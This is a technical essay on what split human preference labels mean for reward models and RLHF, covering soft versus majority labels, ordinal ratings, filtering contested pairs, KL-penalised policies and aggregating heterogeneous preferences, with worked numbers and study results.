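A "no preference" option also protects against biased guessing. Suppose half of annotators have no preference and the other half split evenly between A and B. If those without a preference choose A 70% of the time because it is longer, A wins 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60% of forced choices, even though annotators with a preference are evenly split. A developer who doesn't know how far the guesses lean towards one response can't work out the aggregate preference from anonymous forced choices. With the extra option, the developer would see 25% for A, 25% for B and 50%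 for no preference.

A single button for "neither" still combines different judgments. An annotator might consider A and B equally good, or find them impossible to compare because one is kinder and the other more accurate. Two buttons would separate these cases, as in the robotics and Atari experiments described earlier.

People also differ in how readily they use such an option. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never declared a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, which the paper interprets as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. If so, the measured share of "neither" answers partly reflects people's habits in using the option. Offering it to the same people twice would help. Saravanan and colleagues show that the repeated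 answers reveal how much the tendency to choose "neither" varies between people.

### What existing datasets allow

Even the disagreement between two annotators can be impossible to calculate from public preference data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) couldn't use two well-known datasets to compare the judgments of different groups of annotators. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2, in the form that the study examined, contains only scores combined across annotators. The study could use MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, but each person judged a pair only once, so the dataset can't be used to measure how consistently one annotator chooses.

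Without repeats, a researcher has to replace the missing data with assumptions. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) use information about annotators' backgrounds. They assume that each group has one correct label for each item, and that annotators either give their group's label or ignore it and answer from personal habit. An annotator who often departs from their group is probably careless, while a whole group that departs from the majority on an item probably holds a different view.

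Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data in which 80% of annotators belonged to one group and 20% to the other, with five labels per item. The model's estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumed one correct label for everyone. The model overestimated disagreement between the groups when disagreement was very rare and underestimated it when it was very common.

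The simulated annotators fit the assumption that each group has one view. If 60% of nurses firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, a model that assigns all nurses to one group must treat the minority's labels as noise. A researcher might avoid this by finding a characteristic that separates the two camps, but asking the same nurses to compare A and B again would show that their preferences are firm even without such a characteristic.

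### Too few labels

The three populations differ even if the developer knows that A's true share is exactly 60%. In practice, the developer has a limited number of labels and is also uncertain about the share. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides the variance of a new label into three parts:

variance of a label = variance within annotators + variance between annotators + variance from ignorance of the pool

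The pool is the group of annotators whose judgments the developer wants to predict. The uncertainty has three parts: how much one annotator's answers vary, how much annotators' settled views differ from one another, and epistemic uncertainty about the pool's average. Collecting more labels can reduce only the third part.

If a label for A counts as 1 and a label for B as 0, the variance of a label is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when A's share is exactly 0.6. This variance is entirely within annotators in the wavering population and entirely between them in the firm population. In the guessing population, 0.20 is within annotators and 0.04 is between them.

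Suppose the developer has only ten labels, six of them for A, and initially considered every share equally likely. The expected share is then 0.58, and the variance of a new label is 0.243. Uncertainty about the share in the pool accounts for 0.019 of that variance. With 600 labels for A out of 1,000, that part falls to about 0.0002 and the rest is about 0.24.

With one label per annotator, nobody can separate the first two parts. Lail leaves them combined because it aims to decide where new labels would be most useful, and new labels reduce neither part. The method starts with a language model's prediction of how the pool will vote and counts that prediction as a certain number of labels. For example, a prediction of 60% for A that counts as five labels adds three for A and two for B. With four real labels for A and six for B, the totals would be seven and eight, and A's estimated share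 would be 47%. A small regression on existing labels determines how many labels each prediction counts as.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice. Each die stood for a pool, and each roll stood for an annotator's label. Lail had set each die's bias, so the true disagreement and the true error of each estimate were known. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls from descriptions that ranged from no information to strong hints, and the method then added as many as ten actual rolls.

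The method could largely separate disagreement from ignorance. Its estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with the error, while its estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with true disagreement. With more rolls, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of disagreement stayed at 0.85 to 0.87, close to the true average of 0.892. The language model's stated confidence was much less useful. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the model had no information about a die, and 15 when the model had strong hints and its predictions were almost exactly right.

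The second test used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Lail revealed up to ten labels for each of 3,113 items and compared rules for choosing which 10% of the items would receive new labels. Lail measured error as the sum of the differences between each label's estimated and actual share. The table shows how much the new labels reduced this error.

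| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance of the pool | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing items by total uncertainty was no better than choosing at random, probably because it often selected items on which people really were divided. Targeting ignorance removed 83% more error with the same number of labels. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, since the difference of 0.7 was far smaller than its margin of error. In the regression, the language model's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every item, so nearly all the useful information came from label counts. Lail had also planned to emphasise a different comparison from the one that gave 15.0. The planned comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over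 total uncertainty was inconclusive.

A reward model's probability near 0.6 is a poor reason to request more labels if hundreds of people have already judged similar pairs. But if the pair is unlike those already judged, a few more labels may change the probability a lot.

### A standard outside the labels

In Lail's experiments, the correct answer was the pool's own distribution of labels. A developer could know exactly how the pool's annotators respond to A and B and still not know which response is better.

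Suppose A gives the right dose of a medicine and every annotator recognises this 60% of the time. Suppose instead that B gives the right dose, but A sounds more authoritative and misleads every annotator 60% of the time. Both cases produce the same choices, the same rate of changed answers and the same use of a "neither" option, so no test based on these data can tell them apart, by the same reasoning as in Saravanan and colleagues' impossibility result. Similarly, in the firm population, the 40% who always choose B could be mistaken or could be the only people who know the right dose.

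Annotators can also answer consistently without answering the intended question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two annotators who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Each may give the same answers every time, so their disagreement would look persistent in repeated labels, although they might agree if the instructions were clearer. To detect this, the paper recommends asking annotators how they understand the criterion, or testing whether particular items work differently for different groups.

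To test the confidence reading, a developer needs a way to judge responses that doesn't depend on the annotators whose labels are being interpreted. For prompts with checkable answers, the developer can collect pairs to which the reward model assigns about 0.6 and count how often the favoured response is correct. If it is correct in 120 of 200 pairs, the observed rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and 60% is a reasonable level of confidence. If it is correct in 170, the developer should be about 85% confident in the favoured response for pairs of this kind.

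Verified pairs also make repeats more informative, because the developer can check whether annotators who never change their answers are right more often than those who do. The developer can also use verified pairs to measure label accuracy, which is needed for the earlier conversion from label probabilities to confidence.

But these results apply only to prompts similar to the ones the developer verified. Annotators who reliably spot an arithmetic error may still trust a confident tone in medical advice, so their accuracy in mathematics is weak evidence of their accuracy in medicine. For a reply to a grieving person, there may be no answer to verify. The developer could use experienced counsellors' choices as the standard, but would then also need to have each counsellor compare the same replies twice to measure their consistency. If counsellors choose against their usual answers 20% of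 the time, even a reward model that always predicted those usual answers would match only 80% of their choices.

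## Training on labels that disagree

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three of them choose A. To train a reward model on this pair, a developer must turn the votes into a target t, the probability for A that the model should aim for. If the reward difference is d, the loss is

loss = −t ln σ(d) − (1 − t) ln σ(−d)

If this were the only pair, the loss would be lowest where σ(d) equals t. Developers disagree about what t should be, and the three readings imply different values.

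### From five votes to one target

A majority label records A as the winner and discards the two dissenting votes, so t is 1. The loss is 0.51 at a difference of 0.405, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, and it keeps falling as the difference grows. In practice the difference stays finite, because training stops and a network that scores many similar pairs can't widen the difference for each pair separately. Suppose the data contain thousands of pairs like this one, 60% of annotators favour the politer response in each, and the model can't tell the pairs apart. With five votes per pair, the majority favours the politer response 68% of the time, so the fitted probability is 0.68. With 101 votes per pair it would be 0.98, although the annotators' preferences are the same.

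If three of five annotators chose A, a soft label sets t to 0.6, and the loss is lowest when the reward difference d is 0.405. The developer can instead enter the five votes as separate records. Their total loss is −3 ln σ(d) − 2 ln σ(−d), which is five times the soft-label loss, so the loss per label and the best difference are the same. But a pair with five votes then counts five times as much in training as a pair with one.

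A third way to use the same votes is to draw one at random on each pass through the data. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that this has the same expected loss as training on a soft label. But in the paper's image classification experiments, drawing single votes did better than using soft labels when each image had only a few votes. Training can therefore produce different models from targets that have the same best fit in theory.

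A confidence target is the probability that A is better, given the votes. With even starting odds and independent labels, as in the earlier calculation, a one-vote lead makes this probability equal to the accuracy of a single label, so it is 0.6 if each label is 60% accurate and 0.8 if each is 80% accurate. The best reward differences are 0.405 and 1.39. The first matches the soft label's result only by coincidence, as other votes show.

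| Target for A | 3 of 5 chose A | 5 of 5 chose A | 60 of 100 chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft label or separate labels | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Confidence, labels 60% accurate | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| Confidence, labels 80% accurate | 0.80 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

The population-share reading justifies the soft label as an estimate of the share of people who prefer A. With five votes the estimate is rough (a standard error of about 0.22), but the errors average out over similar pairs. The individual-choice reading justifies the same target if the annotators share the same values and noise. The confidence reading justifies the targets in the last two rows. It also justifies a majority label as an approximation when the votes leave almost no doubt, but a three-to-two vote leaves too much. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that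 the right voting procedure depends on the noise one assumes in annotators' reports.

A developer who cares only about which response scores higher might still prefer majority labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on majority labels and on soft labels, using four datasets with several votes per pair. Soft labels produced smaller reward differences, as expected, but their effect on accuracy was mixed. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%) but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a test of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). When the training data was HelpSteer3, soft labels gave higher accuracy on both tests.

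Training on majority labels usually made the probabilities themselves worse. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. On PPE-P, the MultiPref model scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels, which is worse than always predicting 0.5.

### Contested pairs in two datasets

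How much the target matters depends on how often annotators disagree, and why. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual judgments behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which the datasets' creators had previously released only in combined form. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie or call their choice slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

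They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator had declared a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of causes, more than one of which could apply to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
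|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53. An annotator could reasonably prefer either response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotation error.

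This supports the population-share reading, but the evidence has limits. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts rather than asking the annotators, and when three of the researchers independently classified new pairs, they agreed only moderately. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so some of the apparent differences in taste may come from annotators who would choose differently a second time.

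Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate record. The table shows each model's average probability for the response it favoured, which can't be lower than 0.5. In strongly contested pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

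| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly contested | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Training on all labels lowered the probabilities, as it should, but did so for agreed and contested pairs alike. On MultiPref, a model trained this way gave about 0.67 to a response that nobody had rejected and 0.66 to one that had divided people. Neither number is a usable estimate of the share of people who prefer the response in that kind of pair. The formula can represent an evenly divided pair by giving both responses equal scores, so it doesn't explain the failure on its own. The model did not learn to predict from the text of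 new responses that people would disagree about them.

### Predicting the split as well as the winner

Zhang and colleagues tried reward models that can represent disagreement in more ways. Their main alternative predicts a normal distribution of scores for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' method does, but it also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred a response. If a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B by at least 1.5, that counts as a significant preference for A. A gap of 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a smaller gap counts as a tie. Training matches the predicted probability of each of these judgments to the fraction of annotators who made it. A second alternative, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

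The researchers measured how well a model detects contested pairs as the chance that it rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
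| Single score, all labels | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Normal distribution, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Normal distribution, ties and strengths included | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings | n/a | n/a | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The new models detect contested pairs better than a single score does, with little or no loss of accuracy. But even at the best score, the model ranks a contested pair below an agreed one about a third of the time. Disagreement has also been hard to predict in other tasks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on detecting sexism in Arabic comments, reports that models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones. They beat a simple word-frequency baseline by 0.01 to 0.08 on the same kind of detection score.

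Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't determine the scale of a predicted spread, but that also asking whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one can. Under the normal model, A beats B 60% of the time if its mean is 0.253 higher and the combined standard deviation is 1, but also if its mean is 2.53 higher and the combined standard deviation is 10. If 84% of judgments put A above a bar at 0 and 50% put it above a bar at 1, A's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1.

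Adding these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench in the experiments. But the labels came from an existing reward model or a language model, so the gain may come partly from using a stronger model, and the fitted spread may not match how much people disagree.

Some developers collect labels from language-model judges instead of people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such a judge would declare a tie when people disagreed. On MultiPref, it chose a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs where they disagreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6% and 57.3%. Like a majority label, a single judge's verdict doesn't show whether people would disagree.

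The judge also favored some policies over others where annotators disagreed. In 68% of cases where annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the response that complied, and in 18% it preferred the refusal. For unclear requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn these policies as if they were differences in quality.

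### What "slightly better" means

Many developers ask annotators how much better the chosen response is. An annotator who calls A "slightly better" might mean that the gap is small, that other people would be divided, or that they are unsure A is better at all. One annotator may be certain that A is better, but only by one corrected typo. Another may suspect that B gives a dangerous dose but be unable to check, so A is either much better or no better. Every method of training on these ratings depends on an assumption about what they mean, but few people who use these methods state that assumption.

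Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare several of these methods. One, which Meta used for Llama 2 in 2023, subtracts a margin m from the reward difference:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This treats a rating as strength of preference, in units of reward. It also means that the sigmoid of the reward difference no longer matches the share of votes. Suppose five annotators split three to two, a share of 0.6. If they all call their choice "slightly better", the reward difference that minimizes the loss is 0.73, and its sigmoid is 0.68. If they all say "significantly better", the difference is 2.32 and the sigmoid is 0.91.

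Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiply the loss by the rating instead, which has the same effect as repeating the strongly rated pairs. "Slightly better" counts once, "better" twice and "much better" three times. Suppose the three annotators who chose A call it slightly better, and the two who chose B call it much better. If each vote were a separate record, A would have a total weight of 3 and B would have 6, so the target for A would fall to 0.33. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes weights of 1, 3 and 10, which would reduce the target to 0.13. Weighting like this could protect a minority with a lot at stake, but how much depends on the weights the developer chooses.

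Wang and colleagues compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on the same data, using a model with 70 billion parameters. The plain and margin losses each reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the weighted loss reached 92.7%. The gain could arise because strong ratings mark large differences in quality, which would support treating a rating as strength of preference. It could also arise because annotators make fewer mistakes when they feel strongly, which would support treating a rating as confidence. A test of accuracy can't show which explanation is right.

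In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest telling annotators that rating response A "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer it. The rating is then a statement about other people, and the model is trained on a target of 0.75 with the ordinary soft-label loss. Their one assumption, *marginal unbiasedness*, is that the average rating across annotators equals the true share of the population that prefers A. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198.

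If the assumption holds, finer ratings have the same expected loss as yes-or-no labels but less noise. Suppose 60% of people prefer A. Labels of 1 and 0 then have a variance of 0.24. If 80% of annotators instead choose a tie, scored as 0.5, and 20% choose A, the average is still 0.6 but the variance is only 0.04.

The assumption fails if annotators report how strongly they feel. If three people slightly prefer A and give ratings of 0.75, and two people strongly prefer B and give ratings of 0, the average is 0.45, even though most people prefer A. Liu and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments, because they generated the ratings from an existing reward model's probabilities in a way that made the assumption true. With these ratings, a small Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7% with two rating levels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five.

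Afsharrad and colleagues object that margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to set numbers by hand, and they estimate these numbers from the data instead. In their model, annotators perceive the reward difference with some noise, and thresholds divide the perceived differences into ratings. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 2, a perceived difference between 0.5 and 2 produces "slightly better", and anything above 2 produces "much better". Training fits the thresholds together with the scores, so the data determine how large a difference each rating represents. A rating is again treated as strength of preference.

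On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, this model predicted the exact rating 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When the researchers instead fitted thresholds to reward models that were already trained, the best results were 16.1% and 48.7%. The method also worked well when they shifted every training label by one level, because the thresholds could move too. But it can't adjust for differences between annotators, because it uses the same thresholds for everyone. If one person's "much better" is another's "slightly better", the model treats the difference in vocabulary as noise.

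An adaptive margin doesn't need a human rating. In *ChARM*, a reward model for role-playing chatbots, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compute the margin from how likely the model itself is to generate each response. The margin is large when the rejected response is much less likely than the chosen one. They interpret a large margin as confidence that the label is right. If a label for A has a margin of M, a label for B has a margin of −M. For a fixed M, three votes to two for A give a best difference of M + 0.405. The sigmoid of this difference is 0.80 at M = 1 but 0.36 at M = −1, where the reward model favours B even though the majority chose A.

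In the confidence reading, this resembles the starting odds that the votes then adjust. But a model may assign a response a high probability because it is conventional, and the calculation doesn't check whether likely responses are better. ChARM was 13% better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model at ranking role-playing responses, though it also used extra training data that the model had selected and partly rewritten.

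### Dropping contested pairs

Some developers remove contested pairs instead of choosing a target for them. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded every pair with a weaker rating. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair. They removed 10% of pairs because even these three ratings were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero.

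Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and two find B much better. This procedure keeps the three identical ratings and discards the two strong preferences for B, so it records a unanimous slight preference for A. Across the dataset, a standard measure of agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliability, but choosing similar ratings raises agreement whether or not those ratings are more accurate.

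If disagreement is error, filtering makes labels more accurate. Suppose each of five independent labels is correct 60% of the time, and the developer keeps only pairs where at least four annotators agree. The majority is right in 79% of the remaining pairs, compared with 68% of all pairs. But filtering discards 58% of the pairs, probably including the hardest ones if annotators split most often where mistakes are easiest to make. It also keeps every pair on which at least four annotators made the same mistake.

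If annotators disagree because people's preferences differ, the same filter distorts the share of people that the developer wants the model to learn, because it removes the pairs whose votes were closest to that share. Suppose 60% of people prefer the politer response in every pair. Among the pairs that pass the filter, 71% of labels favour the politer response, so even a model trained on soft labels learns a probability of 0.71. With majority labels, it learns 0.79.

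This second problem seems to be common. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in a response contributed to only 14% of the contested pairs they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so a developer who drops all contested pairs to avoid mistakes also drops many disagreements about length and format. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), on finding arguments with unstated premises, gives some evidence that models perform worse when their labels leave out disagreement. A model trained on soft labels found 71% of the implicit cases, on which annotators disagreed most, compared with 61% for a model trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

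A developer who regards all disagreement as error can still keep the contested pair by training on a confidence target instead of the majority label. The size of the gradient on the reward difference is the gap between the target and the model's probability. When A and B have equal scores, that probability is 0.5, so a majority label, with its target of 1, gives a gradient of 0.5, while a confidence target of 0.6 gives 0.1. The pair then has a fifth of the influence it would have with the majority label, and the developer can change its target if new evidence about the annotators' accuracy arrives.

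## What maximising the score achieves under each reading

After training a reward model, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. If the reward model gives response A a preference probability of 0.6 over response B, the trained policy might produce A 60% of the time, 98% of the time or always, depending on a setting that the annotators' labels don't determine.

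### Rewards with a penalty

Developers rarely maximise the score alone. A reward model is most reliable on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far from them may find text that scores highly for bad reasons. The usual objective for each prompt is therefore

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions as before, and λ is the penalty weight. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the well-known solution:

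π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for response y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, rearrange it to express r(y) in terms of π*, and substitute that into the objective. The starting model's probabilities cancel, which leaves

λ ln Z − λ KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

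With two responses, training multiplies the starting odds of A by e^(0.405/λ), which is 1.5 raised to the power 1/λ.

| Penalty weight λ | A's probability if it starts at 50% | A's probability if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

The policy reproduces the reward model's 60% only if the weight is exactly 1 and the starting model was indifferent between A and B.

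The same formula underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model. Solving for the rewards gives

r_A − r_B = λ ln[π*(A)/π₀(A)] − λ ln[π*(B)/π₀(B)]

DPO puts the right-hand side into the sigmoid and fits the policy to the labels directly, so the question of what the 0.6 means applies to DPO too.

### Sixty per cent, ninety-eight per cent or always

On the individual-choice reading, the annotator values A more and picks B only because their judgement wavers. A policy that gives B 40% of the time copies this wavering and loses an average of 0.16 units of value compared with always giving A. The policy that gives A 98% of the time is nearly right, and it still gives B 2% of the time because training keeps it close to the starting model.

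The confidence reading leads to the same conclusion if both possible mistakes are equally bad. Someone who is 60% confident that A is better can expect to be right 60% of the time by always giving A, but only 52% of the time by giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

On the population-share reading, the same arithmetic shows that always giving A pleases more people, as long as the policy can't tell who is asking. But one policy may answer millions of people, and if it always gives A, none of them see the response that the other 40% prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, a policy that maximises reward without a penalty gives the first response every time.

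Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the reward model's probabilities instead. With more than two responses, each response's probability should equal its Bradley–Terry strength divided by the total strength of all responses. They prove that adding −ln π(y) to the reward achieves this, and that it is the only addition that does, apart from terms that don't affect the result. With two responses, this is the same as using a penalty weight of 1 and a starting model that gives both responses equal probability. They want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

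Applying the method directly to language models rewards variety among all possible strings of text, most of which are gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way, its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. They fixed this by treating meaningful and meaningless responses differently. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the revised method reduced the divergence between the policy and the reward model's probabilities from 2.23 to 1.57.

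Matching also depends on how one counts responses. If A and B have strengths of 3 and 2, A gets 60%. If the policy can word A in two equally good ways, each wording has a strength of 3, and together they get 6 of 8, or 75%, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If a developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same winner. Sun and colleagues call a reward model *order consistent* if it ranks every two responses as the true reward does. A model that scores A 0.001 higher than B and one that scores it 100 higher are equally good by this standard. Training an ordinary classifier to predict winners may therefore be enough, and they suggest that this is easier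 than estimating probabilities.

They also prove that a model whose rankings agree closely enough with noisy labels will probably agree with the true order. But the theorem requires agreement with more than 85% of labels. If annotators split 60 to 40 on most pairs, no model can agree with many more than 60% of the labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to such data.

With a penalty, the size of the gap matters again. Suppose a reward model trained on majority labels gives A a lead of 3 instead of 0.405. The order is the same, but at a penalty weight λ of 1, the best policy now gives A 95% of the time instead of 60%. If every gap grew by the same factor, the developer could undo the change by multiplying λ by that factor, but no single λ can undo a change that stretches some gaps more than others. Halpern and colleagues also point out in their survey that a small error in the reward can move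 a lot of probability when the penalty is weak.

### Small gains for many, large losses for a few

Even when scores rank responses correctly, the ranking may differ from a ranking by average benefit. Suppose 60% of people gain 2 units of benefit from getting A instead of B, and 40% lose 6. The average change is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2, so B is better on average. If people always choose what benefits them, A still gets 60% of the labels, and a policy trained on those labels will favour A.

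If each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 2 choose A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and those who lose 6 choose it with probability σ(−6), or 0.2%. A's share of the labels falls to 53%, which is still a majority. With smaller gains and losses, the randomness in people's choices is enough to make A lose its majority.

| Effect of getting A instead of B | Average effect | A's labels if choices are firm | A's labels if choices are noisy |
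|---|---|---|---|
| 60% gain 0.5, 40% lose 3 | −0.9 | 60% | 39% |
| 60% gain 2, 40% lose 6 | −1.2 | 60% | 53% |
| 60% gain 2, 40% lose 60 | −22.8 | 60% | 53% |

Noise helps because people who care little choose less consistently. Those who gain only 0.5 from A still choose B 38% of the time, whereas those who lose 3 from A choose it only 5% of the time. The mild majority therefore casts a larger share of its votes against its own preference than the strongly affected minority does.

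The sigmoid flattens as the gap grows, so the size of a large gap is hard to infer from people's choices. Raising someone's gap from 0 to 1 increases how often they choose the better response by 23 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds 0.4 points. Once people choose the better response almost every time, their labels look the same whether the gap is 6 or 60.

This use of noise also requires everyone's choices to be equally noisy. If the choices of the 40% who lose 3 were four times as noisy as everyone else's, A's share would rise from 39% to just over 50%, and the labels would favour the wrong response.

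*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how standard training weights people when rewards are linear in a response's features and the differences in features between paired responses are normally distributed. The fitted reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's rewards, where each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. For a single pair, that variance is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), where d is the gap between the person's rewards for the two responses. People with the strongest preferences get the least weight, because the variance falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.10 at 2 and 0.002 at 6.

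Aouad and colleagues also find that when people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average, the response that wins most labels has the higher average reward. They therefore train the reward model to agree with as many labels as possible rather than match the probabilities. On simulated people based on real users, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. The rewards in the table's examples are not symmetric, because a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In those examples, this method would favour A wherever A wins most labels.

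### Average benefit from anonymous labels

Shirali and colleagues ask what a single policy should maximise when people's rewards differ. They prove, under mild conditions, that only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. For example, adding 100 to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, and it raises the average for every response equally, so the ranking by average stays the same. But it can change who is worst off, and therefore which response a developer would choose to protect the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues regard equal weights as the natural choice, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

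They then prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to rank responses by average reward. The 53% in the table could come from the divided population, where A is worse by 1.2 on average, or from a population where everyone gains 0.12 from A. The two populations produce the same labels but have opposite best policies.

Two labels from the same person can distinguish these populations. If asked twice, people in the uniform population would change their answer about half the time, compared with only 13% of the time in the divided population. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of labels to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and correct the DPO loss accordingly. Their correction is approximate because it uses only the first terms of a series. It also can't recover the difference between losing 6 and losing 60, because neither group would change their answers often enough to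 measure.

Richer data allow an exact method. Suppose a panel contains one person of each type, and the developer keeps only unanimous votes. If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the panel members' gains from A, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

because each person's odds of choosing A are e^Δ, and the odds multiply. The sum in the exponent is the average gain times the size of the panel. Take five people, of whom three gain 2 and two lose 6. The sum is −6, so unanimous votes favour B by about 400 to 1, even though A usually wins a simple majority. But only about one vote in 600 is unanimous.

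Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of people, the loss used by such a method can recover the right policy only if it discards every pair on which the panel disagreed. They recommend fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but requires knowing who gave each one.

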